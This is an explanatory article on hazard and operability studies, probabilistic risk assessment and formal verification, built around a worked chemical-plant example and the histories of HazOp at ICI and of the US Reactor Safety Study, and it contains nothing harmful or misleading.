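# HazOp, probabilistic risk assessment and formal verification in the design of dependable systems

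## What are HazOp and probabilistic risk assessment, and why do engineers use them?

In a hazard and operability analysis (HazOp), a team searches a design for ways it could depart from its intended behaviour and so cause harm or disrupt production. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often such departures will combine into an accident, and how severe the accident would be. HazOp began in the British chemical industry in the 1960s, and PRA took its modern form in a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. Engineers sometimes add formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model or program has a stated property.

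HazOp and PRA let engineers look for possible accidents in a design before anyone runs it. Older safety practice relied mostly on rules drawn from past experience. *Trevor Kletz*, Flavell-While's profile of a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, quotes the safety consultant Robin Turney, who considered those rules effective against many conventional hazards but not good enough for an industry with new processes and much larger plants. Reactor designers had even less experience to draw on, because the accident they feared most, a core meltdown in a large power reactor, had not yet happened.

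### A plant that may explode

A small chemical plant shows what the methods are for. It is the introductory example in BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British printing of the international HazOp standard, IEC 61882. One pump moves material A from its supply tank to a reactor, and another moves material B from a separate tank. Both pumps run continuously. A and B combine in the reactor to form a product, C. The reactor must always contain more A than B, or it may explode.

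Each part of the plant has its own design intent, which is the behaviour that the designers want from it. The line that carries A is meant to move A from the tank to the reactor continuously, at a greater rate than B. If pump A stops while pump B keeps running, the plant departs from that intent, which is called a deviation. The drawing shows no alarm to warn of it and no automatic trip to stop pump B. BSI leaves out temperature, pressure, stirring and reaction time, which a real study would have to cover.

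### Hazard, risk, failure and dependability

BSI defines harm as physical injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. By this definition, the hazard in the example plant is the pair of reactive materials, and it exists for as long as the tanks hold them. Specialists in system safety usually define a hazard more narrowly, as a state of the system that can lead to an accident. In the example plant, that state is the reactor holding too little A for the amount of B.

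The choice of meaning affects what an engineer does next. An engineer who treats the hazard as a source will ask whether the plant could hold less of the material or use a milder one, an approach that Trevor Kletz, the ICI adviser, advocated as inherent safety. If the hazard is a state, the engineer will ask how the plant could enter that state and what would prevent it. The second meaning suits formal verification better because engineers can describe a state mathematically and then use a proof to rule it out.

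The 2001 edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard on HazOp defined risk as the combination of the probability that harm will occur and the severity of that harm. The current edition, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", a phrase from general risk management that also covers good outcomes and financial goals. The change brought the standard into line with other international documents, and the standard now describes HazOp as a way to identify risks rather than hazards. The older definition is more useful for calculation because it names two quantities that an analyst can try to estimate, and IEC notes that people often express risk that way.

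An item fails when it can no longer do what its users require of it. Failures and hazards only partly overlap. If pump B fails and stops, production suffers, but A remains in excess and the reactor does not explode. An engineer who looked only for broken parts would miss the case where an operator sets pump B to run faster than pump A, which creates the dangerous state while every component works as its maker intended.

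A safeguard is anything that prevents, detects or limits a deviation or its consequences. A trip that stops pump B when the flow of A falls would be a safeguard, and so would a written instruction to check the level in tank A, though a much weaker one. IEC uses the broader word "control" for any measure that modifies risk, and cautions that controls may not always have the effect people assume.

Dependability is the degree to which people can justifiably trust a system to do what it should, and justifying that trust takes evidence. Dependability also covers more than safety. A plant that never starts will not explode, but nobody could depend on it for product C. The "operability" in HazOp's name reflects this wider concern. On the example worksheet, the team also considers what happens if pump A delivers too much. This does not cause an explosion, but the yield may fall and the product will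 contain a large excess of A.

### What each method takes in and gives out

Engineers use HazOp to find out what could go wrong in a system. The team needs an accurate description of the design, usually detailed drawings of pipes and instruments, and a statement of what each part should do. It also needs people who know different aspects of the system, a trained leader and preferably someone to keep the record. The team applies guide words such as NO, MORE and REVERSE to the design intent to suggest deviations, then discusses the causes and consequences of each. It produces a written list of hazards and operability problems, with existing safeguards, recommended actions and open questions. This list is qualitative and contains no calculated frequencies. The team does not set out to redesign the plant, although BSI tells it to record any solutions that come up. BSI also treats HazOp as an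 addition to sound design under established codes of practice, not a substitute for it.

PRA estimates how often accidents will happen and what their consequences will be. Analysts start from initiating events, such as pump A stopping. They need to know which safeguards should respond, and how often equipment fails or people make mistakes. They follow each event forward through the success or failure of the safeguards, and work back from each safeguard's failure to its causes. The result is a set of accident scenarios, each with an estimated frequency and consequence. In the simplest version of the example plant, the analyst would multiply how often pump A stops by the chance that the trip on pump B fails. Adding up the scenarios gives an estimate of the overall risk, but ranking them is often just as useful to a designer, since it points to the safeguard most worth improving.

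Engineers use formal verification to establish whether a design satisfies a particular property. The engineer supplies a model of the design, or the program itself, and writes the property in a precise logical language. For the plant's controller, the property might be that whenever the flow reading for A does not exceed the reading for B, the controller orders pump B to stop. A successful attempt produces a proof, usually checked by computer, that the property holds in every behaviour the model allows, whereas testing can only sample those behaviours. If the property is false, the tool may find a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates it. Some attempts produce neither a proof nor a counterexample. Even a proof about the controller depends on assumptions about its environment, for example that the flow meters read correctly and that pump B obeys the order.

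Each method therefore leaves a gap that another can partly fill. A HazOp worksheet can record that loss of A may cause an explosion without indicating whether to expect it once a decade or once in ten thousand years. Engineers can use a PRA to estimate the trip's probability of failure without showing that its program is free of a particular error. Both the PRA and the proof, however, depend on somebody identifying the hazard first, because engineers cannot estimate a frequency or specify a property for a hazard nobody has thought of.

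### How HazOp began at ICI

Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company, had good reason to examine its designs more carefully in the 1960s. It was building larger plants quickly, and some of them worked badly. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) describes a xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that the company abandoned within six months of start-up. *Safety first* (C&I, 2016), a magazine history of the company's safety work, reports that serious fires also killed people in 1965, 1966 and 1967.

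HazOp grew out of method study, a technique for improving work by questioning every step of it. ICI managers used a form of it called critical examination to review decisions. Ken Gee, a production manager, tried it on the design of a new phenol plant. A team of three went through the whole design, meeting three days a week for four months. According to C&I, they began with a critical examination of the process and then looked for possible deviations and their consequences. They found many hazards and operating problems that Kletz believed nobody would otherwise have foreseen. He called this the first recognisable HazOp. Rausand (2005) dates the basis of the method to 1963, while Crawley dates the phenol study to 1964.

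Crawley dates the start of HazOp differently. In this account the phenol study only began the method's development, and the fully developed method had its trial run in 1968, on the boiler plant of a new olefines unit. Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell led the trial, and Crawley calls them the real instigators of HazOp, though few people now know their names. Crawley cites Kletz's autobiography for both events, and the two accounts disagree mostly over whether a method begins with its first rough use or its first complete one. Kletz, whom people have often credited with inventing HazOp, had no part in the phenol study because he was busy running existing plants. He began promoting the method only after becoming a full-time safety adviser in 1968.

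In *HAZOP*, Royer traces the method's later publication from a 1974 paper by H. G. Lawley of ICI, through a guide by two ICI colleagues in 1976 and one from the Chemical Industries Association in 1977, to the first edition of IEC 61882 in 2001. The Institution of Chemical Engineers began to offer courses with ICI tutors in 1974, shortly after an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough in England, and the first course was full. Lihou (1990) observed that companies were by then using HazOp very differently from Lawley, and thought their practice looked closer to method study itself, with its questions of what, how, when and where.

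HazOp also spread beyond chemical plants. Offshore oil and gas companies adopted it in the late 1970s, and the standard's worked examples now include an automatic train protection system, an emergency plan and the procedure for sounding a horn in a train yard.

Flavell-While reports that ICI's fatal accident rate fell from 7 deaths per 100 million working hours in 1968 to 2.5 in 1982, and that deaths from process accidents, which had made up 4 of the 7, almost disappeared. But Kletz was also circulating accident reports, setting numerical safety targets and pressing for inherently safer designs during those years, so we can't tell from these figures how much HazOp contributed.

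### How fault trees reached the nuclear industry

American nuclear regulators had wanted accident probabilities since 1950 but had repeatedly failed to get credible ones (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). In 1957 a government study, WASH-740, estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the true figure.

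A mid-1960s attempt to update the study went worse. One contractor, working from limited operating data, put the upper limit at one major accident per 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, which mixed judgement with failure data, ranged from one in a hundred million to one in ten thousand trillion per year. Even the higher of those two figures is about 200,000 times lower than the contractor's limit. The AEC's regulatory staff judged the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish them.

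Aerospace engineers had meanwhile built a better tool, the fault tree. Bell Labs created it in 1962 by combining decision trees with Boolean algebra, the algebra of AND and OR, to analyse the American ballistic missile programme. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Given failure data for the components, an analyst can use the tree to calculate the probability of that event. NASA and aircraft manufacturers developed the technique further.

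The nuclear industry's need for such a tool grew after 1966, when experts realised that a molten core in one of the new, larger reactors might breach the containment building. Until then, designers had counted on the building to keep radioactive material in, however bad the accident. Now they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very unlikely, and for that they needed to estimate its probability. Political pressure added to the need, as a senator wanted the unpublished update and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted the AEC to justify leaving the worst accidents out of its environmental statements.

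In March 1972 the AEC adviser Stephen Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to plan a full study. Hanauer had doubts: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The AEC went ahead. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short official history with the same title as the report it describes, the project took three years and cost $3 million, and Rasmussen and the AEC's Saul Levine directed it. The final report, also known as WASH-1400, appeared in 1975.

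According to Wellock, the Reactor Safety Study's main innovation was to combine fault trees with event trees, which follow an initiating event forward through the success or failure of each safeguard. The 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, almost sixty times the one in a million that regulators had come to assume. Small leaks, human errors and failures with a shared cause contributed more to this risk than the catastrophic ruptures designers had concentrated on. Critics' attacks on the calculations led regulators to disown part of the report in early 1979. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island, which involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, revived interest in the method.

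ICI brought HazOp and probabilistic risk assessment together. According to C&I, it was the first chemical company to adopt numerical risk analysis from the nuclear industry, and it called the method "hazan", short for hazard analysis. Kletz's 1983 textbook covered both HazOp, which identifies hazards, and hazan, which assesses them.

### Who requires these studies

IChemE's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* describes HazOp as a common technique across a range of industries and jurisdictions, but the law more often requires a hazard analysis than HazOp specifically. Since 1992, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration has required employers who hold more than set amounts of highly hazardous chemicals to carry out a process hazard analysis and revisit it at least every five years. Employers may use any of several methods, including HazOp and fault tree analysis.

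In the European Union, the Seveso directive on major accidents requires operators of the most hazardous sites to analyse their accident risks, and HazOp is a usual starting point. France takes a more quantitative approach, with an order of September 2005 that sets out how operators must take account of the probability, speed, intensity and severity of potential accidents. IEC 61882, the HazOp standard, is guidance, and BSI warns users that following a British Standard does not by itself fulfil their legal duties.

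Regulators ask for PRA mainly in the nuclear industry. By 1982 the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, considered PRA important for reviewing licenses, designing new reactors and deciding what to inspect. In 2007 the commission required every application to certify a new reactor design to include a description of a PRA and its results.

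## How does a HazOp team search a design for hazards?

A HazOp team goes through a design one part at a time, states what each part should do, and uses guide words to suggest how it might deviate from that. The international standard IEC 61882 sets out the steps. Its current edition, published in 2016, replaced the 2001 edition. The safety consultancy Primatech compared the two in *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) and found that good practice in the process industries already matched the new text. The 2001 text is therefore still a fair guide to what teams do, apart from a few changes to team size, vocabulary and the stated limits of the method.

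### Scope and team

The project's manager usually starts the study by appointing a study leader. They settle where the system ends, which other systems it connects to, and whose safety or property is at stake. They also decide whether the team will suggest remedies or only identify problems. Because the leader can seldom force anyone to act on the team's recommendations, BSI wants someone with enough authority to take responsibility for them before the study begins.

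The leader should have training and experience in HazOp and should not be closely associated with the project or its design team, because a leader who had helped to design the plant would be examining their own work. A recorder writes down the findings. The designer explains how a deviation could arise and how the system would respond, and a user, such as a plant operator, explains what the deviation would mean in practice. Maintenance staff and other specialists join when the team needs them. If a contractor designed the system, both the contractor and the client should send people.

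In 2001 BSI expected a HazOp team to have at least four people and rarely more than seven, since larger teams work more slowly. In 2016 IEC dropped those numbers and asked instead that the team cover every relevant area of knowledge. Primatech presumes that the committee wanted to avoid a norm that would be wrong for some studies. Primatech's own practice guide describes a typical team of three to eight people. It also suggests including a senior engineer who has never worked on the process, because people who all know a plant well may share the same mistaken assumptions.

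### Parts and elements

For a chemical plant, the team usually works from piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show how the pipes, vessels, valves and instruments connect. The leader divides these diagrams into parts, which chemical engineers call nodes, so that the team can state a clear design intent for each. A complex or very hazardous system needs smaller parts.

In a chemical plant, a part is generally a length of pipe or a vessel. Some companies save time by treating a major vessel and several lines as one part, though Primatech warns that teams may then miss scenarios. Two leaders may well divide the same plant differently. Primatech expects the two studies to reach equivalent results but concedes that nobody has proved this empirically.

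The team then breaks the design intent of each part into elements. For a part that moves something, BSI suggests using the material, activity, source and destination as elements. An element may have characteristics, such as the temperature of a material or the rate of a transfer. IEC now calls elements "properties", and chemical engineers often call them parameters.

Primatech reports that HazOp teams often take parameters such as flow and pressure from a checklist without working out what the designers intended each part of the plant to do. These teams will probably miss hazards, because they cannot look for departures from an intention they have not stated.

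### The guide words

The team applies each guide word to each element in turn. NO, MORE, LESS, AS WELL AS, PART OF, REVERSE and OTHER THAN describe changes in what happens. EARLY and LATE concern clock time, while BEFORE and AFTER concern the order of steps. The readings below follow BSI's examples, with some of the process readings reworded to fit fluid flow.

| Guide word | Fluid flow | Data or control signals |
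|---|---|---|
| NO | Nothing flows | No signal passes |
| MORE | The flow rate is too high | Data passes faster than intended |
| LESS | The flow rate is too low | Data passes more slowly than intended |
| AS WELL AS | Impurities flow with the fluid | An extra or spurious signal is present |
| PART OF | Only part of the intended transfer takes place | The signal is incomplete |
| REVERSE | Fluid flows backwards | Normally not relevant |
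| OTHER THAN | The wrong material flows | The signal is incorrect |
| EARLY | Flow starts before the set time | The signal arrives before the set time |
| LATE | Flow starts after the set time | The signal arrives after the set time |
| BEFORE | Flow starts too soon in a sequence of steps | The signal arrives too soon in a sequence |
| AFTER | Flow starts too late in a sequence of steps | The signal arrives too late in a sequence |

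BSI compares the search to filling in a matrix, with guide words as the rows and elements as the columns. The team can work down the columns or along the rows, and in principle should get the same result. Some cells stay empty because the combination makes no sense, such as NO temperature. Other combinations need interpretation. AS WELL AS flow, for example, can mean that something else happens while the fluid flows, such as a chemical reaction that blocks the pipe.

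Applying a guide word can be useful even when the result makes little sense as a fault. In BSI's worksheet for the alarm system on an offshore platform, the team applies REVERSE to the signal that starts the alarm. They find no meaningful fault, but notice that the platform has no way to sound an "all clear" and recommend developing one.

IEC now expects the leader to choose the applicable combinations in advance, which saves the team time. Primatech advises leaders to let the team add its own interpretations, and warns that American regulators may cite companies whose staff do not take part in every aspect of the study.

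### Causes, consequences, safeguards and actions

When a combination suggests a credible deviation, the team asks what could cause it and what would follow. Beginners often confuse deviations, causes and consequences. In an example from Primatech, a maintenance worker replaces a check valve, which lets fluid through in only one direction. Applying REVERSE to this step gives the deviation "valve installed backwards". Poor maintenance is a possible cause, and an obstructed pipe is a consequence. If the team writes "poor maintenance" in the deviation column, it may overlook other possible causes of the same mistake, such as a badly marked valve.

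Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (2022), advise teams to ignore the design's existing protective systems when they assess consequences, so that the record shows how bad the event could be if the protection failed. BSI similarly wants teams to record every hazard and its causes, even if an alarm already guards against it.

The team waits until then to consider whether the safeguards are good enough. In BSI's example of an oil vaporiser, a furnace that boils oil inside a heated coil, the coil may overheat and fail if the oil stops flowing. The design already has a low-flow alarm and a high-temperature trip, but the team notes that protection depends on the operator responding quickly. It therefore recommends considering a device that closes the main burner valve automatically when the flow is low.

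The recorder notes who must carry out each action. The leader then moves to the next interpretation, guide word or element, until the team has examined every part.

Primatech allows a HazOp team about two hours to examine a simple part of a design, two to four for a medium one and four to six or more for a complex one, in sessions of three to six hours. At those rates, a plant with 40 medium parts would need 80 to 160 hours of meetings.

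### The worksheet for the line that carries A

In the example plant, where A must stay in excess of B, BSI examines the line that carries A, including pump A. The elements of the line's design intent are the material (A), the activity (continuous transfer at a higher rate than B), the source (the tank for A) and the destination (the reactor). A team of six produces the twelve entries condensed below.

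| Guide word and element | Deviation and possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO material A | Tank A is empty | Explosion | None | Consider a low-level alarm on tank A, and a trip at a still lower level that stops pump B |
| NO transfer of A | Pump A stops, or something blocks the line | Explosion | None | Measure the flow of A; fit a low-flow alarm and a low-flow trip that stops pump B |
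| MORE material A | A tanker delivers more than tank A can hold | Tank overflows into a bounded area | None | Consider a high-level alarm |
| MORE transfer of A | Pump A is the wrong type or has the wrong impeller | Lower yield; product contains a large excess of A | None | Check pump flows during commissioning and revise the commissioning procedure |
| LESS material A | Low level in tank A | Inadequate flow, possible explosion | None | Same as for an empty tank |
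| LESS transfer of A | Partial blockage, leak or weak pump | Explosion | None | Same as for no transfer |
| AS WELL AS material A | Contaminated delivery | Unknown | Staff analyse each tanker's contents before unloading | Check the operating procedure |
| AS WELL AS transfer of A | Corrosion, erosion, crystallisation or decomposition | Depends on details not yet available | Not assessed | Consider each possibility when the details are available |
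| AS WELL AS destination | Some A leaks out of the line | Pollution, possible explosion | Piping follows an accepted code | Put the trip's flow sensor as close to the reactor as possible |
| REVERSE transfer of A | Pressure in the reactor exceeds the pump's discharge pressure | Reactor contents contaminate tank A | None | Consider a non-return valve |
| OTHER THAN material A | Wrong material in tank A | Unknown; depends on the material | Staff check the identity of each tanker's contents | None |
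| OTHER THAN destination | The line breaks and no A reaches the reactor | Pollution, possible explosion | Integrity of the piping | Check the piping design; specify a trip that responds fast enough to prevent an explosion |

The most important entry is "no transfer of A", which comes from applying NO to the activity. With pump B still running, the reactor could explode, so the team judges the situation unacceptable. It makes one member, JK, responsible for the action on the flow measurement, the low-flow alarm and the trip that stops pump B.

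The team has not yet specified where the trip's sensor should go or how quickly the trip must work. It settles these points later, while discussing other deviations. Applying AS WELL AS to the destination suggests that some A might leak out on its way to the reactor. If the sensor were near pump A and the leak were further along, the sensor could show a normal flow while too little A reached the reactor. The team therefore asks for the sensor to be as close to the reactor as possible.

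When the team applies the guide word OTHER THAN to the destination, it finds a worse case, in which the line breaks and no A reaches the reactor. Pump B keeps adding B until the trip stops it, so the team asks for a trip fast enough to prevent an explosion. BSI gives no figure for the response time, and the team could not calculate one without knowing the reactor's volume, the flow rates and how much excess A the reactor normally holds.

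A designer who read only the worksheet entry for "no transfer of A" would fit a trip that might fail in two of the situations the team had identified, so whoever writes the trip's specification has to collect its requirements from the whole worksheet.

### The same method on a train

HazOp works in much the same way when information, rather than a chemical, flows through the system. BSI's example is automatic train protection, which applies a train's emergency brake if the train goes too fast. Antennae on the train receive signals from trackside equipment about safe speeds and stopping points. Tachometers measure the train's actual speed, usually from the rotation of the wheels, and an onboard computer compares this with the safe speed.

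Here the elements are the input signal, the antennae and the tachometer. The team applies the guide words to the characteristics of each element. NO speed on the tachometer suggests a sudden wheel lock. The wheels would stop turning while the train slid on, and the tachometer might show zero. A computer comparing zero with the speed limit would not brake, so the action is to check what protects against this. AS WELL AS speed covers wheel spin, which may give several speed readings.

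The input signal has an amplitude and a frequency. When the team applies the guide word OTHER THAN to the frequency, it finds that the antenna might pick up a signal from the adjacent track and pass the wrong value to the computer. The design has no safeguard against this, and the team must find out whether it needs one. The same sheet also lists physical faults. An antenna could hit the track if its mountings fail, so a team member has to make sure that its cable would hold it clear.

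Most of the twelve entries end in a question or a check, whereas several of the chemical plant entries end in new equipment. This is partly because the team is working from a block diagram that omits much of the detail. None of the entries uses a timing guide word, although a late signal could let a train enter a slower section before the computer received the new limit. BSI presents the worksheet as an illustration and does not claim it is complete.

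### HazOp for software

The train worksheet covers the computer's inputs but not its program. If the program compared the two speeds wrongly, none of the twelve entries would reveal it. To examine the program, a team needs a description of the software. BSI lists data flow diagrams, object-oriented design diagrams, state transition diagrams, timing diagrams and logic diagrams as suitable descriptions.

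The choice of diagram matters because software has no pipes for the team to follow. *RIL-1101*, a report on hazard analysis for digital control systems in nuclear plants, notes that connections in digital systems are less obvious than wires and pipes. If engineers miss such a connection, components they believe to be independent backups may give less protection than expected.

Software engineers often draw their designs in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagram types. On a UML state diagram, the team can treat each change of state as an element. Suppose the controller for the example plant has two states, "pumping" and "tripped", and should change from pumping to tripped when the flow of A falls too low. The guide words then suggest these deviations:

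- NO: the controller stays in the pumping state, perhaps because it is still using an old flow reading.
- LATE: it trips only after too much B has entered the reactor.
- REVERSE: it returns from tripped to pumping as soon as the flow of A recovers, while the reactor is still short of A.

REVERSE, which BSI considers normally irrelevant to data signals, therefore identifies a plausible and dangerous fault in this design.

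Some variants of HazOp replace the guide words with terms that suit computers better. In Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), a version for systems that contain computers, the team treats a flow of information as a service and considers omission, commission (providing the service when it is not wanted), early or late delivery, and wrong values. Aerospace engineers widely use a simpler related method, functional failure analysis, which has only three prompts: a function is absent when required, present when not intended, or incorrect. Fewer prompts make the study shorter, but the team must remember the many ways a function can be incorrect without a prompt for each.

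### What the team writes down

BSI describes two styles of recording. With full recording, the recorder notes the result for every combination of guide word and element, including those that raised no concern. This is cumbersome, but it gives an auditor evidence that the study was thorough. With recording by exception, the recorder notes only the hazards, operability problems and follow-up actions. These records are easier to manage, but they show much less about how thorough the team was, and a later team may have to repeat the work. BSI regards recording by exception as the minimum and advises care.

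The chemical plant's worksheet has only twelve entries, although four elements and eleven guide words make 44 combinations. It has no entries for the guide word PART OF or for the source of A. A reader cannot tell whether the team considered those combinations and found nothing credible, or never discussed them.

In either style, the team should number each hazard, problem and question, list the parts it examined and explain why it left out any others. It should also record the revision number of every drawing it used, since a finding about an old drawing may not apply to the plant as built. BSI wants the records archived and referenced in the hazard log, if the system has one. IEC now also asks for the marked-up drawings, which can prevent misunderstandings about which part or change a written entry describes.

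Many teams use software to fill in worksheets. BSI does not object to this, but it discourages programs that replace the study leader by working through a checklist of ready-made combinations. Such a program can produce a printout that looks like a HazOp even though nobody derived the deviations from the system.

### When to do the study

BSI considers a HazOp best done just before the design is frozen, because earlier drawings lack the detail the team needs to answer its own questions and later changes are more expensive. Designers need to know about major hazards at the concept stage, so BSI recommends using simpler methods then, followed by a HazOp once the detailed design exists.

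A plant usually needs more than one HazOp study during its life. The 2016 edition of the IEC standard divides that life into six stages, which IChemE lists as concept, development, realisation, utilisation, enhancement and retirement. HazOp can help at every stage except concept. For example, a team can examine the commissioning instructions before start-up, and later check how a proposed modification would affect the rest of the plant. Retirement deserves attention because dismantling a plant can create hazards that normal operation does not.

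IEC also allows a team to study a design in steps as it develops, so that the designers can act on early findings, but the completed study must match the final design. If the designers make significant changes in response to the findings, BSI suggests reconvening the team to check the changes for new hazards.

### How HazOp differs from FMEA

A HazOp team starts from a deviation and works back to its causes and forward to its consequences. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), by contrast, the analyst lists the ways a component could fail and traces the effect of each on the system, working only from cause to consequence.

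An FMEA of pump A would start with failures such as the pump stopping or delivering too little, and trace their effects to the explosion. It would not cover a blocked line or an empty tank unless the analyst also examined the line and the tank. The HazOp team finds all of these causes by considering what could stop A from arriving. It also finds that tank A might contain the wrong material, even though every pump, pipe and valve may be working.

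FMEA works better than HazOp when one component needs close study. The HazOp worksheet groups several faults together as a weak pump, a leak or a partial blockage, and gives little detail on how the proposed trip might itself fail. An FMEA of the trip would examine its sensor, logic and relay in turn, and could identify a sensor that sticks at its last good reading. BSI recommends using HazOp to identify critical equipment and then applying FMEA to it. It recommends a fault tree for studying several deviations at once or estimating likelihood.

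### What the standard admits HazOp can miss

A HazOp team examines a design one part at a time, but a serious hazard may involve several parts. In the example plant, the danger depends on the balance between the flows in two lines. If an operator sets pump B to run too fast, the flow of A remains normal, so a low-flow trip on A does not activate. The team should find this case when it reaches the line for B and applies MORE to the transfer. It must then remember that the trip it recommended earlier does not cover it.

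BSI acknowledged in 2001 that teams could deal with links between parts of a system by tracing the implications of a deviation from one part to the next, but in practice frequently did not. IEC now tells teams to follow causes and consequences across the whole system. It also warns that teams may not follow up every possibility in a highly interlinked system, and may need a more rigorous analysis of events. Primatech suggests adding "global nodes" that represent the whole plant, so that the team considers events that affect many parts at once, such as a flood or a power cut.

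Omissions from the drawings also limit the search. In 2001 BSI stated that teams do not consider activities and operations missing from the design description. BSI's simplified drawing leaves out stirring, for instance, so nothing in it would prompt a team to ask what happens if A and B do not mix properly. In 2016 IEC said, less strongly, that teams "might not always" consider what is missing. IEC suggests extra prompts, such as access and maintenance, and a final "common sense check" against a checklist. These additions should help, although a checklist mostly contains problems that somebody has met before.

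BSI says that even with good drawings, nobody can guarantee that a study will identify every hazard, and that the designers of a complex system should not depend on HazOp alone. *HAZOP Failure* (Feltoe, 2013) describes completeness as an ideal that teams can approach only "asymptotically", by following good practice. Its requirements for a good study include a competent leader, an available and compatible team, a common language, a well-reviewed design and accurate technical information.

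Mocellin and colleagues warn that the orderly procedure can give people a false sense that the analysis is comprehensive. A leader can ensure that the team discusses every combination of guide word and element, but whether anyone thinks of the right cause depends on the team's knowledge and experience. BSI gives no estimate of how many hazards a competent team will miss.

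## How is a hazard list produced and kept up to date?

A HazOp recorder fills in the worksheet one deviation at a time, in the order the team searched the design. A hazard list needs one entry for each dangerous state of the system, so someone has to rearrange the worksheet entries. BSI notes that when a team has recorded every combination, its findings may need to be "distilled out" of the worksheets.

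### From worksheet rows to hazards

On the worksheet for the line that carries A, six of the twelve entries list an explosion as a certain or possible consequence. Their causes range from an empty tank to a broken pipe, but all six lead to the same state, in which the reactor no longer contains more A than B. That state is the hazard, and the explosion is its consequence. Grouping the worksheet's entries by the state they lead to gives three hazards.

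| Hazard | Causes on the worksheet | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| H1: B reaches or exceeds A in the reactor | Tank A empty or low; pump A stopped or weak; line blocked, leaking or broken | Explosion |
| H2: A escapes from its tank or line | Tank overfilled; line leaking or broken | Spill, pollution |
| H3: Tank A contains something other than pure A | Contaminated or wrong delivery; backflow from the reactor | Unknown |

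Two worksheet entries are missing from this table. One is that too much A lowers the yield, which is an operability problem. The other, on corrosion, erosion, crystallisation and decomposition, is still an open question, although it may later supply causes for a leak or a blockage.

Sorting the entries also reveals links that the team did not record. For reverse flow, the worksheet lists only the contamination of tank A. But no A reaches the reactor while the line runs backwards, so reverse flow also belongs under H1 if pump B can still deliver. The same is true of a wrong delivery, because a tank full of something else supplies no A. When the team examines the line for B, it can also list pump B running too fast under H1.

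### Where the entries come from

Engineers start the hazard list long before the HazOp, which needs detailed drawings. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the American military standard for managing hazards, calls for a preliminary hazard list at the concept stage. An amended version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is now current. To compile the list, the contractor reviews accident reports, hazard logs, test records and disposal plans from similar systems. A preliminary hazard analysis then adds a first assessment of each risk and possible ways to reduce it. In the example plant, H1 should be on the list before anyone draws the piping, because the chemists already know that the reactor needs an excess of A. The HazOp mainly adds the ways the plant could lose that excess.

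Checklists and codes of practice are a quick way to find problems that other engineers have already met, such as a tank with no protection against overfilling. *Identifying Hazards and Operational Problems*, a chapter in a process safety textbook, cautions that codes often set only minimum requirements and may not fully apply to the plant being studied.

Accident records can alert a team to events it would have dismissed as incredible, and to activities the drawing does not show. The same chapter cites Khan and Abbasi's survey of 3,222 process industry accidents between 1926 and 1997, about 41% of which happened during transport. Tankers deliver A to the example plant, but the flow sheet does not show their journey. The records are also incomplete, because companies do not report every accident and an explosion may destroy the evidence of its cause.

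Functional failure analysis needs only a list of functions, so engineers can use it before they have chosen any equipment. For example, they would ask what happens if the function "keep A in excess" is absent, whatever the reason. FMEA adds faults inside components, and HazOp adds dangerous states that arise while all the equipment works. Operators know how people run the plant, and might tell the team that the night shift starts pump B first to save time, which no design document would show.

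### Wording, merging and linking

Engineers who combine these sources will find the same hazard described in different words. Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, matched the hazard logs of two contractors competing for one British defence contract. One log listed "exposure to excessive noise" and the other "high audible noise level". The second wording describes a state of the system and also covers the danger that noise could reveal a position to an enemy, which the first leaves out. In another case, one contractor wrote only "human error", while the other listed problems a designer could fix: a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals.

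It is safer to merge entries only if they describe the same state. In the example plant's list, a single entry called "explosion" might cover both the wrong proportions in the reactor and a fire at the tanks, even though these need different safeguards.

The engineer then links each hazard to its causes and consequences. One cause may lead to several hazards, as when a broken line for A leads to both H1 and H2. *Identifying Hazards and Operational Problems* gives a more complex example, in which waste heat from a furnace makes the steam that drives a cooling pump. If the pump that feeds water to the boiler fails, the furnace's steam tubes overheat. The cooling pump also loses its steam, so hot gas at high pressure enters the distillation equipment. An engineer who linked the water pump's failure only to the furnace tubes would miss the hazard to the distillation equipment.

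### Severity and the risk matrix

The Department of Defense sorts accidents into four severity categories. An accident belongs in a category if it could cause any one of the results in that category's row.

| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
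| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible but significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness with at least one lost work day | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness with no lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The engineer also chooses a probability level and looks up the combination in a risk matrix.

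| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to occur often in an item's life | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: may be assumed not to occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

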